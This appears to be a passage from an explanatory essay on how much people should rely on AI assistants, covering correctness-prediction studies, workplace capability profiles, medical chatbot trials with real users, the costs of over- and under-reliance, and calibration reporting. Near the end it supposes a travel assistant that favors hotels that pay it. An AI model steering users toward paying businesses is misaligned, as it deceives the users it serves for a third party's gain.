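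The researchers also trained a simple program to predict, from a question's ratings, whether a given model would answer it correctly. These are its average results across 15 models:

| What the program had to predict | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 |

Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast scores 0.5 on this measure, because the forecast is the same for every question. The program also did much better than the people in the study by Steyvers and colleagues who judged answers from the accompanying explanations, although the questions were different.

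A user's own work is probably more like a new benchmark than a familiar task, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that the drop on new benchmarks was mainly in reasoning models, which lost 0.05 to 0.11. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, and the benchmarks had few very hard questions and no long tasks with tools, so we can't tell from these results how well the method would work for current agents.

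In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) apply a similar method to jobs. They estimated the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models from about 19,500 benchmark questions, and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most for their main activities. All six models had similar profiles, strong in factual knowledge and language and weak in planning actions and reasoning about objects. The method combines the ability estimates with the employees' answers to give each model a score for each activity. The score is for comparing options and isn't a probability of success. The researchers describe it as a way to choose what to pilot, not as a replacement for a pilot. In tests on simulated models, the method ordered pairs correctly 90% of the time, but the researchers haven't yet compared its scores with results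 on real work.

They also argue that a less capable system can be more useful if its failures are predictable. The contract example supports this. Suppose one assistant is right 97% of the time and its errors follow no pattern. Another is right 94% of the time, but all its errors are in foreign-language contracts, which make up 10% of the work. The company can read those contracts by hand and leave the rest unchecked, for an average gain of 9 minutes per contract. With the more accurate assistant, its best option is to check everything, for an average gain of 6.7 minutes.

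### Testing people and assistants together

An assistant's accuracy on its own can be a very poor guide to what people achieve with it. In a randomized study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 members of the public used chatbots for medical advice. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026), the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of the scenarios when researchers tested them alone, but people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) reports that laypeople in such experiments do no better than those without a model, largely because they struggle to give it the information it needs.

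Hua and colleagues tested three models with invented patients. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning" and mentions only later that they have diabetes and skipped an insulin shot. Together with the patient's other symptoms, these details suggest a life-threatening complication. All three models began with advice for food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about chronic illness or medication. A patient who stopped reading there might go to bed instead of seeking urgent care.

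Across four cases like this, the models gave home-care advice before learning anything more in 9 of 12 conversations. When the researchers added an instruction to ask the most important questions first, this happened in none of the 12. But only one of the three models then began by asking the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication. The instruction got the models to ask before advising, but it didn't ensure that they learned the decisive fact. The experiment was small, with one run for each case and model.

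How researchers test medical chatbots can also greatly change the results. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes that study for using descriptions written by clinicians, which don't match how patients talk. It reports that more natural conversations raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and that changing only the required answer format could move a model's accuracy on a single case from 0% to 100%.

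Realistic conversation helped in this study, but real people did badly in the one by Bean and colleagues. The difference is probably that a researcher who writes a patient's message knows which facts matter and includes them, while a real patient often doesn't. Neither kind of test can replace watching the intended users use the assistant.

Models are not always reliable on real patients' questions either. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians judged 888 answers from four chatbots to 222 such questions. Between 5% and 13% of the answers were unsafe, depending on the chatbot. Those models are now old, but the study shows that accuracy on textbook-like scenarios can overstate how reliable a model is, even without user mistakes.

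The company with the contracts should therefore use the accuracy of its staff and the assistant together in the formula. If employees upload the wrong version of a contract 2% of the time, an assistant that never misreads a date will still give them the wrong date in some of those cases.

### Relying too little

Relying too little on an assistant also wastes time, though the loss is easy to miss. If the contract assistant is 99.5% accurate, a company that refuses to use it loses about 149 hours for every 1,000 contracts. A company that uses it but checks every answer loses only about 33 hours compared with unchecked use, so excessive checking wastes much less time than refusing to use a good assistant.

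The calculation also left out the errors people make when they read contracts by hand. If they misread 2% of the contracts, unchecked use breaks even at an accuracy of 93.3% instead of 95.2%. Comparing an assistant with perfect work instead of people's actual work makes it look worse than it is.

In medicine, relying too little on an assistant can mean a missed diagnosis. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial from March 2026, gave half of 68 students access to a language model. Those students got the diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model made the diagnosis and none of the others did. The students' training may explain why they did so much better than members of the public did in the study by Bean and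 colleagues, but the cases and models also differed. The trial doesn't show that practicing specialists would gain as much.

Manzini and colleagues also worry that distrust could be most common among older people and communities that technology has harmed before, in which case the benefits would go mainly to people who are already better off.

A general warning that AI makes mistakes probably does little to help people who rely on an assistant too much or too little. At best, it lowers a user's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, as the request to look for bugs did with GPT-5.2-Codex. People who rely too much need help at the points where errors occur. For example, an assistant can ask for missing facts before giving advice, or wait for approval before making a payment. People who rely too little need evidence that the assistant works, which they can get at little risk by using it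 for a while and checking its work.

### What users can't find out for themselves

Some errors are too rare for any single user to measure. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant makes a dangerous mistake less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester would have to check about 30,000 cases and find none. A developer with millions of users can collect that many and also run trials with ordinary people before release. Manzini and colleagues note that safety evaluations have mostly focused on the models themselves and neglected what happens when people use them.

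Developers could also publish their models' calibration, meaning how well the models' confidence matches their accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at recent reports on nine families of models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and found no calibration results in any of them, though OpenAI had included some in its 2023 GPT-4 report. Producing these results isn't difficult, because most benchmarks already record whether each answer is right, and the developer can add the model's confidence, which users of closed models often can't see.

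Alignment is harder still for users to judge. Manzini and colleagues want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices, and outside bodies such as auditors and regulators. A developer can publish which uses it considers unsuitable and have a separate internal team test the model. But it has commercial reasons to withhold some information, and companies that break voluntary commitments often face few consequences. A regulator can demand to know whether a travel assistant favors hotels that pay, check the answer, and give users a way to seek compensation.

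Users need less trust when they have enough outside evidence of this kind. Most patients know nothing about the motives of hospital staff, but they can feel confident because licensing and professional rules constrain what the staff do. AI assistants don't yet have established standards like these. It can also be unclear who should answer for a failure when one company trains the model and another builds the assistant. The first may not have foreseen how others would use the model, and the second may have no way to inspect it.
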